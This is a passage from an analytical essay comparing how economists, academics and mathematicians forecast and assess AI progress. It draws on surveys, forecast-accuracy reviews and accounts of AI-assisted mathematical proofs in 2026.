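| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 11% |

Unlike the made-up pair, who disagree mainly about capability, economists disagree almost entirely about effects. Disagreement about effects makes up 16.1% of the variance in their growth forecasts, and disagreement about capability makes up 0.3%. Both figures are small next to the first row because most economists were very unsure what growth would be even if they knew how capable AI would become. The pattern was the same for superforecasters, AI experts and the public. It also held for labour-force participation, where disagreement about effects made up 40% of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2050 and disagreement about capability made up 0.2%.

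The bottom row is so small because it equals the variance in people's probabilities of rapid progress multiplied by the square of the gap in average growth between the scenarios, and for the economists that gap works out at only about one percentage point. For the made-up pair, it is 5.4 points. Economists disagreed about capability, but this barely affected their growth forecasts because, as a group, they thought that even rapid progress would add little to growth by 2030.

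The calculation also understates disagreement about capability because it merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario. The middle half of economists gave slow progress probabilities from 17% to 60%, so some of what the calculation counts as disagreement about effects is disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate. But economists' growth forecasts for those two scenarios were close (2.0% and 2.6%), so correcting this would probably move only one or two of the 16 points.

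Forecasts for 2050 have a bigger problem, because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not afterwards. Two people who both assume rapid progress until 2030 may disagree about 2050 because one expects AI to keep improving and the other expects it to stall. The method counts that as a disagreement about economics. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s in both the moderate and rapid scenarios, so the choice of scenario made little difference to that forecast for 2050.

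In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion, that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics. Published forecasts cover a far wider range than the survey did, with additions to annual growth of 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Some of the highest assume AI that can replace nearly all human labour, which is more than most of the survey's respondents seem to have had in mind. Forecasters at the extremes may well disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, even though economists disagree mainly about its effects.

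### Bottlenecks, adoption and the historical record

In their written explanations, the economists most often gave slow adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably, because businesses had to reorganise around them. Economists also pointed to bottlenecks, such as the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and to drags on growth unrelated to AI, such as trade wars and an ageing population. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10% a year, since none ever has.

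Bottlenecks limit how much AI can raise output. Suppose AI does half of the work that goes into everything people buy, at no cost, while the other half still needs people. Everyone can move to the second half, so output doubles, but it can't rise further however capable AI becomes. If this takes 30 years, it adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth. If AI does 90% of the work instead, output rises tenfold, which adds about 8 points a year over the same period. The limit disappears only if AI can do all of the work.

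People who expect faster change think AI will eventually do all of it, or close enough. Bayesian Investor forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times larger. The blog post gives three main arguments:

- Past technologies spread slowly because existing companies had to adopt them. AI that can run a company could start new ones and drive the old ones out of business, without having to hire many people.
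- Population growth raises GDP, and AI that can do human work is like a very fast-growing population.
- The remaining limit would be how quickly factories can build robots, and manufacturing can grow by more than 20% a year.

The first argument is a serious objection to the survey's design, which treats capability and adoption as separate questions. If AI itself speeds up adoption, for example by founding companies, the history of electricity is a poor guide, because electricity could not do this. Some respondents who forecast high growth made a related point about science, expecting AI to produce breakthroughs large enough to outweigh any drag on growth.

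But a robot factory needs land, permits, metal and power, which AI can't copy as it copies software. A government could also slow the process down. The forecast of 32% therefore requires very capable AI and also every other essential input to become plentiful at about the same time. Economists are right to ask for evidence of that, but history is a poor guide here too, because it contains no case in which machines could do most human work. Karger and colleagues accept that, by displaying past growth rates prominently, their survey may have pulled forecasts towards those rates.

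Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists is an example of an AI specialist getting the economics wrong. In a June 2026 interview, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes at length, Hinton called the forecast "way early" and gave two further reasons for the mistake, both of which an economist with no knowledge of neural networks could have raised in 2016. One was that cheaper scans led hospitals to order more of them. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and hospitals order twice as many scans, they need just as many radiologists. The other was that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and spent his days interpreting scans alone, whereas most radiologists do much else.

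Townhall concludes that AI will mainly raise productivity and that people need not lose their jobs to it. Evidence from one profession can't support such a general claim, because demand for scans had room to grow and demand for other work, such as tax returns, may not.

### Whose forecasts came true

Forecasts of capability are easier to check than forecasts of growth, and most have proved too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. His sources included his own published forecasts, answers from the expert panel that Karger and colleagues used, and statements by company leaders.

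| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
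| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own predictions on the first two measures were higher than most people's. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

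This ranking is a reason to doubt that a good general forecasting record carries over to AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where it often works to assume that things will carry on much as before, but that assumption works badly for a technology that is improving quickly. Their caution about AI was not obviously unreasonable at the time, but knowledge of the field turned out to be more useful than a general forecasting record.

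Todd's method makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. He wrote in October 2026, and many of the forecasts were for the end of that year. A forecast that AI has already passed is certainly too low, but one that looks too high may still come true by December. He also graded himself, and his measures are not independent, since the same improvements in AI raise scores in both maths and programming. These problems can't explain the gap between a forecast of 32% and a result of 94%, but they make the order of the groups less certain than the general finding that forecasts were too low.

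Forecasters did better in other reviews. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on most of the other tests, although they underestimated AI's hacking ability by 20 points. So forecasts for the next twelve months could be accurate in the same period in which longer forecasts failed badly.

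The most aggressive forecasters erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, project members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, a rate at which a development that the scenario places a year away takes 16 months. The aggressive forecasters' error was much smaller than that of the researchers who expected a famous maths problem to remain unsolved until the 2050s.

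The cautious forecasters have been right about the economy so far. Todd notes that most people, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there hasn't been one. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the political commentator Richard Hanania thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, so he is all the more puzzled that the growth and job losses have not arrived.

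The absence of rapid growth so far is only weak evidence for the economists' view. Bayesian Investor expects growth of 32% a year but did not think the effects would become obvious until about 2030. Someone with that view and someone who expects growth of 2.5% a year forever would both have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026, so observing one should hardly change anybody's mind.

The growth figures for 2030 may not show which of the four groups forecast best, because their median forecasts for the late 2020s differ by a tenth of a percentage point. The groups disagree mainly about the 2040s and about what happens if AI progress is rapid. Forecasts that assume rapid progress can't be scored if progress is slower.

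## Academics in the humanities, social sciences and sciences

Among American college teachers, those in English are the most hostile to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and those in business are the least. Their hostility doesn't show what they think AI can do, since some professors dislike chatbots because they write poorly, and others because they write well enough to make take-home essays pointless.

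Academics object to AI on at least three grounds, which surveys often blur:

- AI can't do the work, for example because it doesn't understand what it writes
- AI does the work badly or unfairly, for example by inventing sources or by exploiting writers whose work it learned from
- AI shouldn't do the work even if it can, for example because students learn by struggling with an essay

Better AI systems could disprove the claim that AI can't do the work, and they could stop inventing sources. But these improvements would not compensate the writers whose work the systems were trained on. They also wouldn't resolve the objection of a teacher who thinks students should write their own essays, and if anything would give that teacher more to worry about.

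### Teachers and students

In *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, Angehr, Bloem and colleagues (2026) analyse a survey of more than 3,000 college teachers. The College Board, the nonprofit behind the SAT exam, ran the survey in the summer of 2025. Teachers gave their overall view of AI in higher education as negative, neutral or positive.

| Discipline | Negative | Positive | Had used AI in their job |
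|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 17% | 73% |
| History | 58% | 21% | 78% |
| Humanities | 58% | 22% | 77% |
| Social sciences | 51% | 29% | 81% |
| Arts and music | 49% | 21% | 71% |
| Foreign and classical languages | 48% | 29% | 77% |
| Natural sciences | 41% | 36% | 77% |
| Mathematics | 34% | 37% | 74% |
| Engineering | 30% | 50% | 83% |
| Computer sciences | 27% | 54% | 84% |
| Health sciences | 26% | 49% | 86% |
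| Business and communications | 25% | 52% | 88% |

Teachers who had used AI in their job were less likely to be negative about it (38%) than those who hadn't (69%). But differences in use explain little of the gap between fields. If users and non-users in every field had matched those averages, about 46% of English teachers and 42% of business teachers would have been negative, a gap of 5 points instead of 41. English and mathematics teachers were almost equally likely to have used AI, yet English teachers were nearly twice as likely to be negative. The figures for use are also on the high side, because they include teachers who used AI only to catch plagiarism.

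How teachers assess students is a better explanation. English teachers rely mostly on essays written at home, whereas mathematics teachers can more easily set a test in class. In English, 60% of teachers reported regular or frequent incidents of student AI use that required intervention, compared with 27% in mathematics. Angehr and colleagues think this difference in assessment largely explains the pattern, though they did not test it against other explanations. One business professor had replaced research papers with projects in which students were supposed to use AI.

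On this explanation, many English teachers are hostile to AI because it is capable. The College Board's *College Faculty Weigh in on the Role of AI in Higher Education* describes how David Miller, a professor of English and philosophy, gave an early chatbot an essay question he had set for years and judged its answer a solid B or B+. A teacher with that experience has seen firsthand what AI can do, and may resent it for that reason.

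Teachers were less impressed by AI in their own work. Those reluctant to use it sometimes gave ethical reasons, such as a language professor who called it a product of theft, but more often they said it wasn't good enough. A history professor said that every use so far had meant fact-checking mediocre summaries. Someone can consistently think that AI can pass a first-year course but can't help a historian with research.

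Watson and Rainie found similar divisions in a survey of 1,057 teachers in November 2025. In *The AI Challenge*, their report for the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University, they caution that the results are not generalisable because the sample consisted of teachers the association already knew. Among arts and humanities teachers, 40% never used generative AI, compared with 26% of the whole sample. Fears about students' careers were common among arts and humanities teachers (66%), but also among engineers (48%), who were mostly favourable to AI in the College Board survey. An engineer who believes that AI works may both find it useful in class and expect it to take graduates' jobs.

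For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth, an American university, between June and September 2026. The students' views of AI's value and harms varied widely by discipline. Even so, 92% agreed that using AI harms writing skills, and 84% said it was changing jobs in their intended field rather than eliminating them. Only about 108 of the students (9%) studied humanities, so percentages for that group have a margin of error of about 9 points.

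The Dartmouth study could eventually show more than the others because it is the first wave of a panel survey and included 332 students who had not yet arrived on campus. If Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon question the same people again, they can see whether those who went on to study English and engineering disagreed before they took a course.

### Sociologists and physical scientists

*Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) found few differences between computational sociologists and their colleagues in how they use and think about AI. The survey covered 433 people who had recently published in sociology journals, about half of whom had written papers involving computational methods such as machine learning. The researchers had expected that half to use AI more and think differently about it. About a third of all respondents used generative AI at least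 weekly, mostly for help with writing.

Only 4.5% of the sociologists surveyed agreed that they could trust what AI produced. Those more familiar with AI trusted it only slightly more. Judging from the results, the most familiar would score about 0.9 points higher than the least familiar on a five-point scale. Someone with low trust in AI may still find it useful. One respondent treated it like a mediocre research assistant and gave it simple jobs that were easy to check. Another was "wholly against" its use in social science, and better performance might not change that view.

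Forty percent of the sociologists agreed that AI would improve over the next two or three years. Alvero and colleagues call this high optimism, although it is less than half. The question is one of the few in these surveys about the pace of progress. Questions about trust are a poor substitute, because a person can distrust a chatbot in 2025 and expect a much better one in 2027.

Physical scientists' views about learning seem to matter to whether they use AI. Atherton, Descamps and colleagues (2026), in *Faculty Orientations Shape Adoption of AI in Research and Teaching*, studied 90 scientists, mainly chemists, physicists and astronomers, who had won an award for both research and teaching. They combined nine related answers into a score for each person's orientation towards AI. Each extra point multiplied the odds of using AI in research by 5 and in teaching by 4.3. For someone with an even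 chance of using AI in research, one extra point would raise that chance to 83%.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the answers that counted most towards the score were about wanting to use AI in teaching and being excited by it, and people who want to use a tool generally do. More interestingly, Atherton and colleagues compared what the ten highest and ten lowest scorers wrote, and found that both groups saw benefits and limitations. The low scorers thought that expertise comes from slow, effortful work, which AI lets students skip. Some of them accepted machine learning for analysing data and objected only to chatbots. The high scorers also knew that AI made mistakes, and one admitted to thinking less independently, but they treated these as problems to manage.

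Two chemists can agree about what a chatbot gets right and wrong and still disagree about whether students should use it. The scientists' scores were only weakly related to where they got their information about AI. The sample is small and unusual, but the findings are a reason to doubt that sceptical scientists are simply uninformed.

### Why academics might underrate AI

Alexander Kustov, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argued in a series of essays in 2026 that academics underrate AI, partly because its capabilities are uneven. Suppose a chatbot invents a source when a historian asks about an obscure archive, but writes a program for a colleague that sorts 10,000 letters by date. If both generalise from one task, the historian will conclude that AI is useless and the colleague that it is brilliant. Academics are more likely than most people to ask about obscure subjects,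 and they notice the errors.

Another reason is the delay between testing a model and publishing the result. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, by Iacono (2026), examined 40 studies of AI from the year to July 2026. In the journal articles, the newest model tested was typically 395 days old when the article appeared. In preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, it was 56 days old. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that scholars who wait for journals have an older picture of AI than those who read preprints.

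According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the average time between a model's release and the publication of a medical study testing it rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Researchers did move to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up. If they had kept to the mix of models they used in 2023, the delay would have reached about 33 months.

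Slow journals only partly explain why published papers describe outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that tested language models and found that the models were usually already behind the best available ones when tested. On an index that combines many measures of ability, the median gap was 10.5 points, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. However, they had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points.

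An outdated test is more misleading when a paper presents its results as if they applied to AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts do this. They describe a hypothetical study that tests a small, cheap model with no web search, but whose abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract could reasonably conclude that AI can't diagnose patients.

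Bayes' rule shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the best current systems can diagnose well. A small old model would probably have failed in either case, say with probability 0.95 if the best systems can diagnose well and 1 if they can't, so the study should lower the doctor's estimate only to 49%. But if the doctor wrongly assumes that the study tested the best systems, and also assumes that a capable system would fail such a test one time in ten, correct reasoning lowers the estimate to 9%.

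Delay doesn't prove that the sceptical papers are wrong about today's systems. As Gringras and Salahshoor put it, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A newer model might fail the same test, and someone has to rerun the test to find out. Iacono suggests that claims about what AI can do go out of date fastest, while findings about trust, learning and institutions often hold for longer.

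Kustov also answers critics who complain about "slop", meaning worthless AI-generated work. According to a summary of *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI, Part III*, he replies that academics were producing slop at scale long before chatbots, by citing papers they hadn't read and searching their data for publishable results. This is a fair objection to anyone who compares AI with an ideal scholar instead of a typical one. But it doesn't show that AI's work is good, and a tool that makes poor papers easier to produce could add to the problem.

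In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, another political scientist, Kevin Munger, agrees that many academics will resist AI by reflex. He points to a selection effect, in which people become academics partly because they will give up a higher salary for a job where nobody can tell them what to do. But Munger also thinks AI makes expertise more necessary in the medium term. He describes an amateur who used AI to estimate how many people take weight-loss drugs and repeated several beginners' mistakes in survey design. The mistakes were noticed because the answer was absurd, but a plausible wrong answer might have needed an expert to catch it.

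### Do the humanities lack checks on error?

Saunders, in *Why Are the Humanities Missing the AI Moment?*, offers a deeper explanation for one group of academics. Saunders, also a political scientist, asks why humanities scholars have contributed so little to public debate about AI, when their predecessors helped people make sense of printing and industrialisation. His argument has three parts:

1. Disciplines differ in how strongly the outside world corrects them. An engineer's bridge can fall down and a doctor's patient can die, and people remember who was responsible. A literary theorist whose framework turns out to be wrong may pay no price.
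2. Clever, well-trained people are good at defending what they already believe. Without outside correction, a discipline rewards skilful defence over accuracy.
3. Some humanities scholars have a theory that treats outside criticism as an exercise of power, so they can dismiss it without answering it.

Saunders qualifies nearly all of this. He says historians can be corrected by archives and linguists by recordings of speech. He accepts that the research on how clever people defend their beliefs is contested, and that he is making his own inference when he applies it to whole disciplines. He lists many humanities scholars who write seriously about AI, and says that a group of right-wing writers has the same weakness. One reader added that a profession can receive plenty of correction and still explain it away, as when a hospital records a preventable death as a complication.

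The essay contains no data on what humanities scholars believe about AI, and the College Board results support its argument only weakly. Physics and chemistry have about the strongest outside checks of any subject, yet natural scientists were 16 points more negative than business teachers. How much each subject relies on take-home essays explains the ranking better. The checks also apply to work within a discipline, not to forecasts about AI. Machine-learning researchers find out every day whether their programs work, yet they expected AI to take much longer than it did to solve a famous maths problem.

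English professors get better feedback than engineers on whether AI can write a student's essay, because they have read thousands of student essays and can judge the results for themselves. Scholars get less feedback on sweeping claims about what machines can never do, which they can repeat for decades without having to test.

### The case for refusing AI

Some of the most prominent academic critics of AI are experts on language and the mind. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, set out her case in a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*. Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and part of her argument is that language models receive only the forms, because developers train them to predict strings of text. She and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a hypothetical octopus that has access only to the form of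 language and, however intelligent it is, learns only patterns in that form.

Bender adds that understanding a conversation requires working out what the speaker intended, because the meaning is not in the text. Suppose someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. If a friend says yes, the person will probably infer that they should take one, but the friend can truthfully deny having said so. People also work out what the writer intended when they read a book by an author they will never meet. If reading and writing work this way, a program that produces an essay has not done what a student does when writing one.

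The rest of Bender's case is about how people treat one another. She objects to comparing brains with computers because the comparison makes people seem simpler, and machines wiser, than they really are. She says technology companies hide the workers who label data and check answers but advertise prestigious ones, such as the 260 physicians who helped with a health chatbot. She rejects the idea that expertise in computing is general while everyone else's is limited to a "domain". She therefore advises humanities scholars to refuse AI in teaching and research, partly because each refusal makes it easier for others to refuse.

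M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, uses machine learning to study social media but warns in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026) against letting commercial systems make scientific judgments. Researchers may treat a language model as objective when it reflects the people who built it and the texts it learned from. They may also drift towards questions that AI can handle, and mistake those for all the questions worth asking. If everyone does this, a field ends up with one set of methods and the same blind spots. Commercial models also make studies impossible to repeat, because companies don't disclose the training data and can change a model without notice. Crockett recommends open models and tools built for specific tasks.

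In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest and 17 co-authors compare AI with earlier products that universities helped to promote, including tobacco and combustion engines. They argue that scientists now regret their part in the spread of these products. Tobacco companies paid for university research and cited it as proof that cigarettes were safe. In an article featured on Digital Humanities Now, co-author Iris van Rooij says the AI industry also funds a lot of academic research on AI, which could distort it in the same way. In a news article from Radboud University, where Guest works, the researchers say that AI can't produce academic work of real quality, and that universities exist to foster critical thinking, not to follow industry.

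Replication Index's *Against the "Against"* (2025) replies that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical. A scientist who checks everything a chatbot writes is using it differently from one who pastes its output into a paper unchecked. This distinction answers worries about errors, but not about who pays for the research.

### Which premises have lasted

The critics combine claims about capability with claims about values, and progress in AI affects them differently.

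| Premise | Kind | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't produce academic work of real quality (Radboud University) | Capability | False in mathematics, and in need of new tests elsewhere |
| Language models learn only form (Bender) | Capability, if it implies that they will fail at tasks | A poor guide to what they can do |
| Marketing makes AI seem more capable than it is (Crockett) | Capability | Partly right about companies, but most forecasters expected too little |
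| Commercial models are secretive and change without notice (Crockett) | Reliability | Still a problem |
| Industry money can distort research (Guest and colleagues) | Institutions | Unaffected by better models |
| Students and scholars should do their own thinking | Values | Unaffected by better models |

The claim that AI can't do real academic work has held up worst. Once AI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, nobody could defend the claim about academic work in general, though it may still be true of some subjects. Bender quotes two art historians, Drimmer and Nygren, who wrote in 2025 that AI had so far shown only how poorly equipped it was for historical research. They were judging the systems of the time, so their conclusion needs checking against newer ones. They also argued that the intellectual and ethical harms outweighed any benefit, and a better system would weaken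 only part of that argument.

Whether language models understand anything is harder to settle. Kustov says that the "stochastic parrot" critique, that language models repeat words without understanding them, is false for modern models that process images as well as text. These models do receive more than text, but Bender could reply that a picture file is only another kind of form, and no exam score would prove her wrong. Her argument predicts less about performance the more it concerns what understanding is. Even if she is right that a model understands nothing, a student who relied on her argument to predict that AI would never write a competent essay would be mistaken.

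Crockett anticipates the objection that criticism of AI goes out of date, and writes that changes in the technology don't give current insights an "expiration date". This is right for conflicts of interest and narrow research questions. The complaint about secrecy has also held up. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an index of AI companies' transparency whose average score recently fell from 58 to 40. Crockett's warning about exaggerated claims has held up less well, because most forecasts of AI's capabilities have turned out too low.

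Refusing to use AI also has a drawback that Bender's lecture doesn't address. People who never use a system have to learn what it can do from other sources, often company announcements or journal articles about old models. A scholar can avoid depending on these by following recent tests, without using AI for any work.

Kustov's argument also has a gap, because even if AI can write a publishable political science paper, it doesn't follow that political scientists should let it. They might value the paper mainly for what the author learned by writing it, as Munger does when he says that expertise comes from the experience of research. Kustov calls it incoherent to treat any trace of AI as a moral stain on a piece of work. It would be incoherent as a test of quality, but a scholar can also refuse AI because of how the work is made, just as people boycott well-made clothes because of how the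 factory treats its workers.

A survey could separate these positions by adapting Quinnipiac's question about medical scans. It could ask professors whether they would still object if AI wrote essays or analysed interviews as well as the best people in their field. Evidence of progress ought to matter to those who dropped their objection, because their concern was capability, but it would be irrelevant to those who kept it.

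## Mathematicians in 2026

In 2026, mathematicians saw AI match the best people in their field. It solved problems that they had failed to solve for decades, and they could check the solutions by their own standards. By the autumn, few prominent mathematicians denied that AI could prove hard theorems, though they still disagreed about what this meant for their profession. This is consistent with the idea that evidence from people's own field persuades them where general arguments about AI fail, but other explanations are also possible.

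### From "quite safe" to the Riemann hypothesis

Early in the year, a school student asked Martin Hairer whether AI would make mathematicians useless. Hairer has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he hadn't seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea, according to *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), The Star's reprint of a February New York Times interview.

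He had just tested this with colleagues in a project called First Proof. They took ten questions from their own unpublished research, so that no model could find the answers online. The best public systems struggled with many of them on a single attempt. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, with other attempts included, AI eventually solved six to eight of the ten by one organiser's informal count. In June, 30 mathematicians graded answers to a second set of ten problems, and at least one of the four systems tested had solved seven of them. Hairer told Johnson that "everybody's impressed", but complained that checking the output took a lot of effort.

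Much bigger results came between May and November.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 |
| July | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, uses Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939 |
| August | OpenAI announces solutions to ten more open problems |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids |
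| October 6 | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results, and soon withdraws three of the manuscripts |
| November 20 | Alpöge posts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, produced with Claude |

Even people who followed AI closely didn't expect the last of these so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who uses AI in his own work, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. After the first of the two was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

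Mathematicians didn't have to trust the companies to accept these results, because OpenAI and Alpöge wrote their proofs of the two Millennium problems in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. Even a company with something to sell can't make an invalid proof pass this check. People still have to confirm that the code states the right problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent groups declared full confidence in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

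Lean doesn't show who had the ideas, though. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times) reports that Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and that, by his own account, Claude then "far outpaced" him. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, told NPR he believed OpenAI had been tipped off about their method (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI denies using their work. A mathematician who distrusts AI companies therefore has to accept the theorem, but can still doubt a company's account of how its AI found it.

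Some reasons for doubting AI's abilities were outdated within weeks. In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium problems as out of AI's reach. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, then pointed out that nearly all of AI's most celebrated results were counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Gowers added that language models could find difficult proofs too, and one has since famously proved the Riemann hypothesis.

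### Interviews at the July congress

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming graduate students to Fields medallists, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. To its reporter's surprise, many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future, and expected it to complement them.

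Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, announced at a press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He was confident that AI would very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do. He also hoped to use the publicity from his medal to direct others into AI safety.

Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. He thought people would supply new theories and AI would fill in technical details, and that what mathematicians consider a technical detail would change as AI got stronger. The reporter heard similar views from many others. There is precedent for this view, since computers took over long calculations without putting mathematicians out of work.

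Deng and Tsimerman disagreed more about what work would be left for people than about what AI could already do. Deng's prediction is hard to test because it allows for almost any amount of AI progress. If AI solves a problem that seemed to need creativity, mathematicians can call that kind of problem technical and work on others. Someone who reasons this way could keep the same forecast for the profession even if AI solved every remaining Millennium problem. The forecast would be wrong only if mathematicians ran out of other work.

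For several mathematicians, that other work was building theories, meaning inventing new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman replied that people had also said AI would never do mathematics, and had later said it would do contest problems but never research. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do, but it doesn't show whether or when AI will be able to build theories. The reporter didn't count how many people held each view, and the interviews took place before Navier–Stokes, so they are a poor guide to opinion at the end of the year.

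### Graduate students and postdocs

Mathematicians without permanent jobs were much gloomier. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 of them from nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. The survey ran from September 17 to October 8 and spread through departmental email lists and word of mouth. The table combines its findings with percentages from its charts, as reported by Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* and The Algorithmic Bridge.

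| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| How has your chance of staying in academic mathematics changed over the last couple of months? | 69.9% decreased | 9% increased |
| Will AI make it harder or easier for you to get a tenure-track job? | 76.3% harder | 7% easier |
| Has AI made you more or less motivated to do research? | 76.5% less | 10% more |
| If you use AI for research, do you enjoy it? | 54.8% no | 31% yes |
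| How would you feel if AI solved a problem you had worked on? | 33% very unhappy | 2% very happy |

The survey measured career expectations and feelings, not how people responded to an argument. It included no questions about what AI could do, as one respondent complained. The question about staying in mathematics didn't mention AI, although the survey was about AI. A student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would give the same answer as one whose chance fell to 10%.

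People can expect AI to damage their careers even if they don't think it is any good. One respondent gave AI a simple lemma to prove, got a faulty proof and called the exercise a waste of time and money. The same person still expected AI to affect their career, because others would assume they had used it. Another used AI to get more done and was pessimistic because they expected it to overtake them within a year or two.

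Job security also affects how people feel about AI. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool for him at this stage of his career. A graduate student may rate its abilities just as highly and dread it for that reason. Departments judge young mathematicians by the problems they solve, and AI can now solve many of the problems that a supervisor might once have given them.

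Brandenberger and colleagues say the survey isn't rigorous data collection, and people upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone answered before October 6, so the results don't show how young mathematicians reacted to the 722 manuscripts or to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Who changed their minds

Daniel Litt is one of the few mathematicians who gave a numerical forecast of AI progress. In March 2025 he bet a colleague that AI would not be able to write a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030, giving AI a 25% chance of success. A year later he expected to lose, according to New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026). If that means he put the chance above 50%, his odds more than tripled, from 1:3 to above 1:1. He changed his estimate before AI had solved any of the famous problems in the table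 above.

*Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the best first-hand account of being persuaded by direct evidence. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who works on combinatorics and theoretical computer science at Oxford, writes that she didn't believe AI could solve major problems until she saw it herself at the end of July. Soon a single prompt could solve some problems she had tried and failed to solve. The unit distance result had been public since May, so hearing about a success doesn't seem to have been enough to convince her.

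Others report similar experiences. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too unreliable, then tried them and were surprised. These early adopters may have been easier to persuade than colleagues who never tried them. In The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, a columnist admits having assumed three years earlier that language models couldn't do original mathematics.

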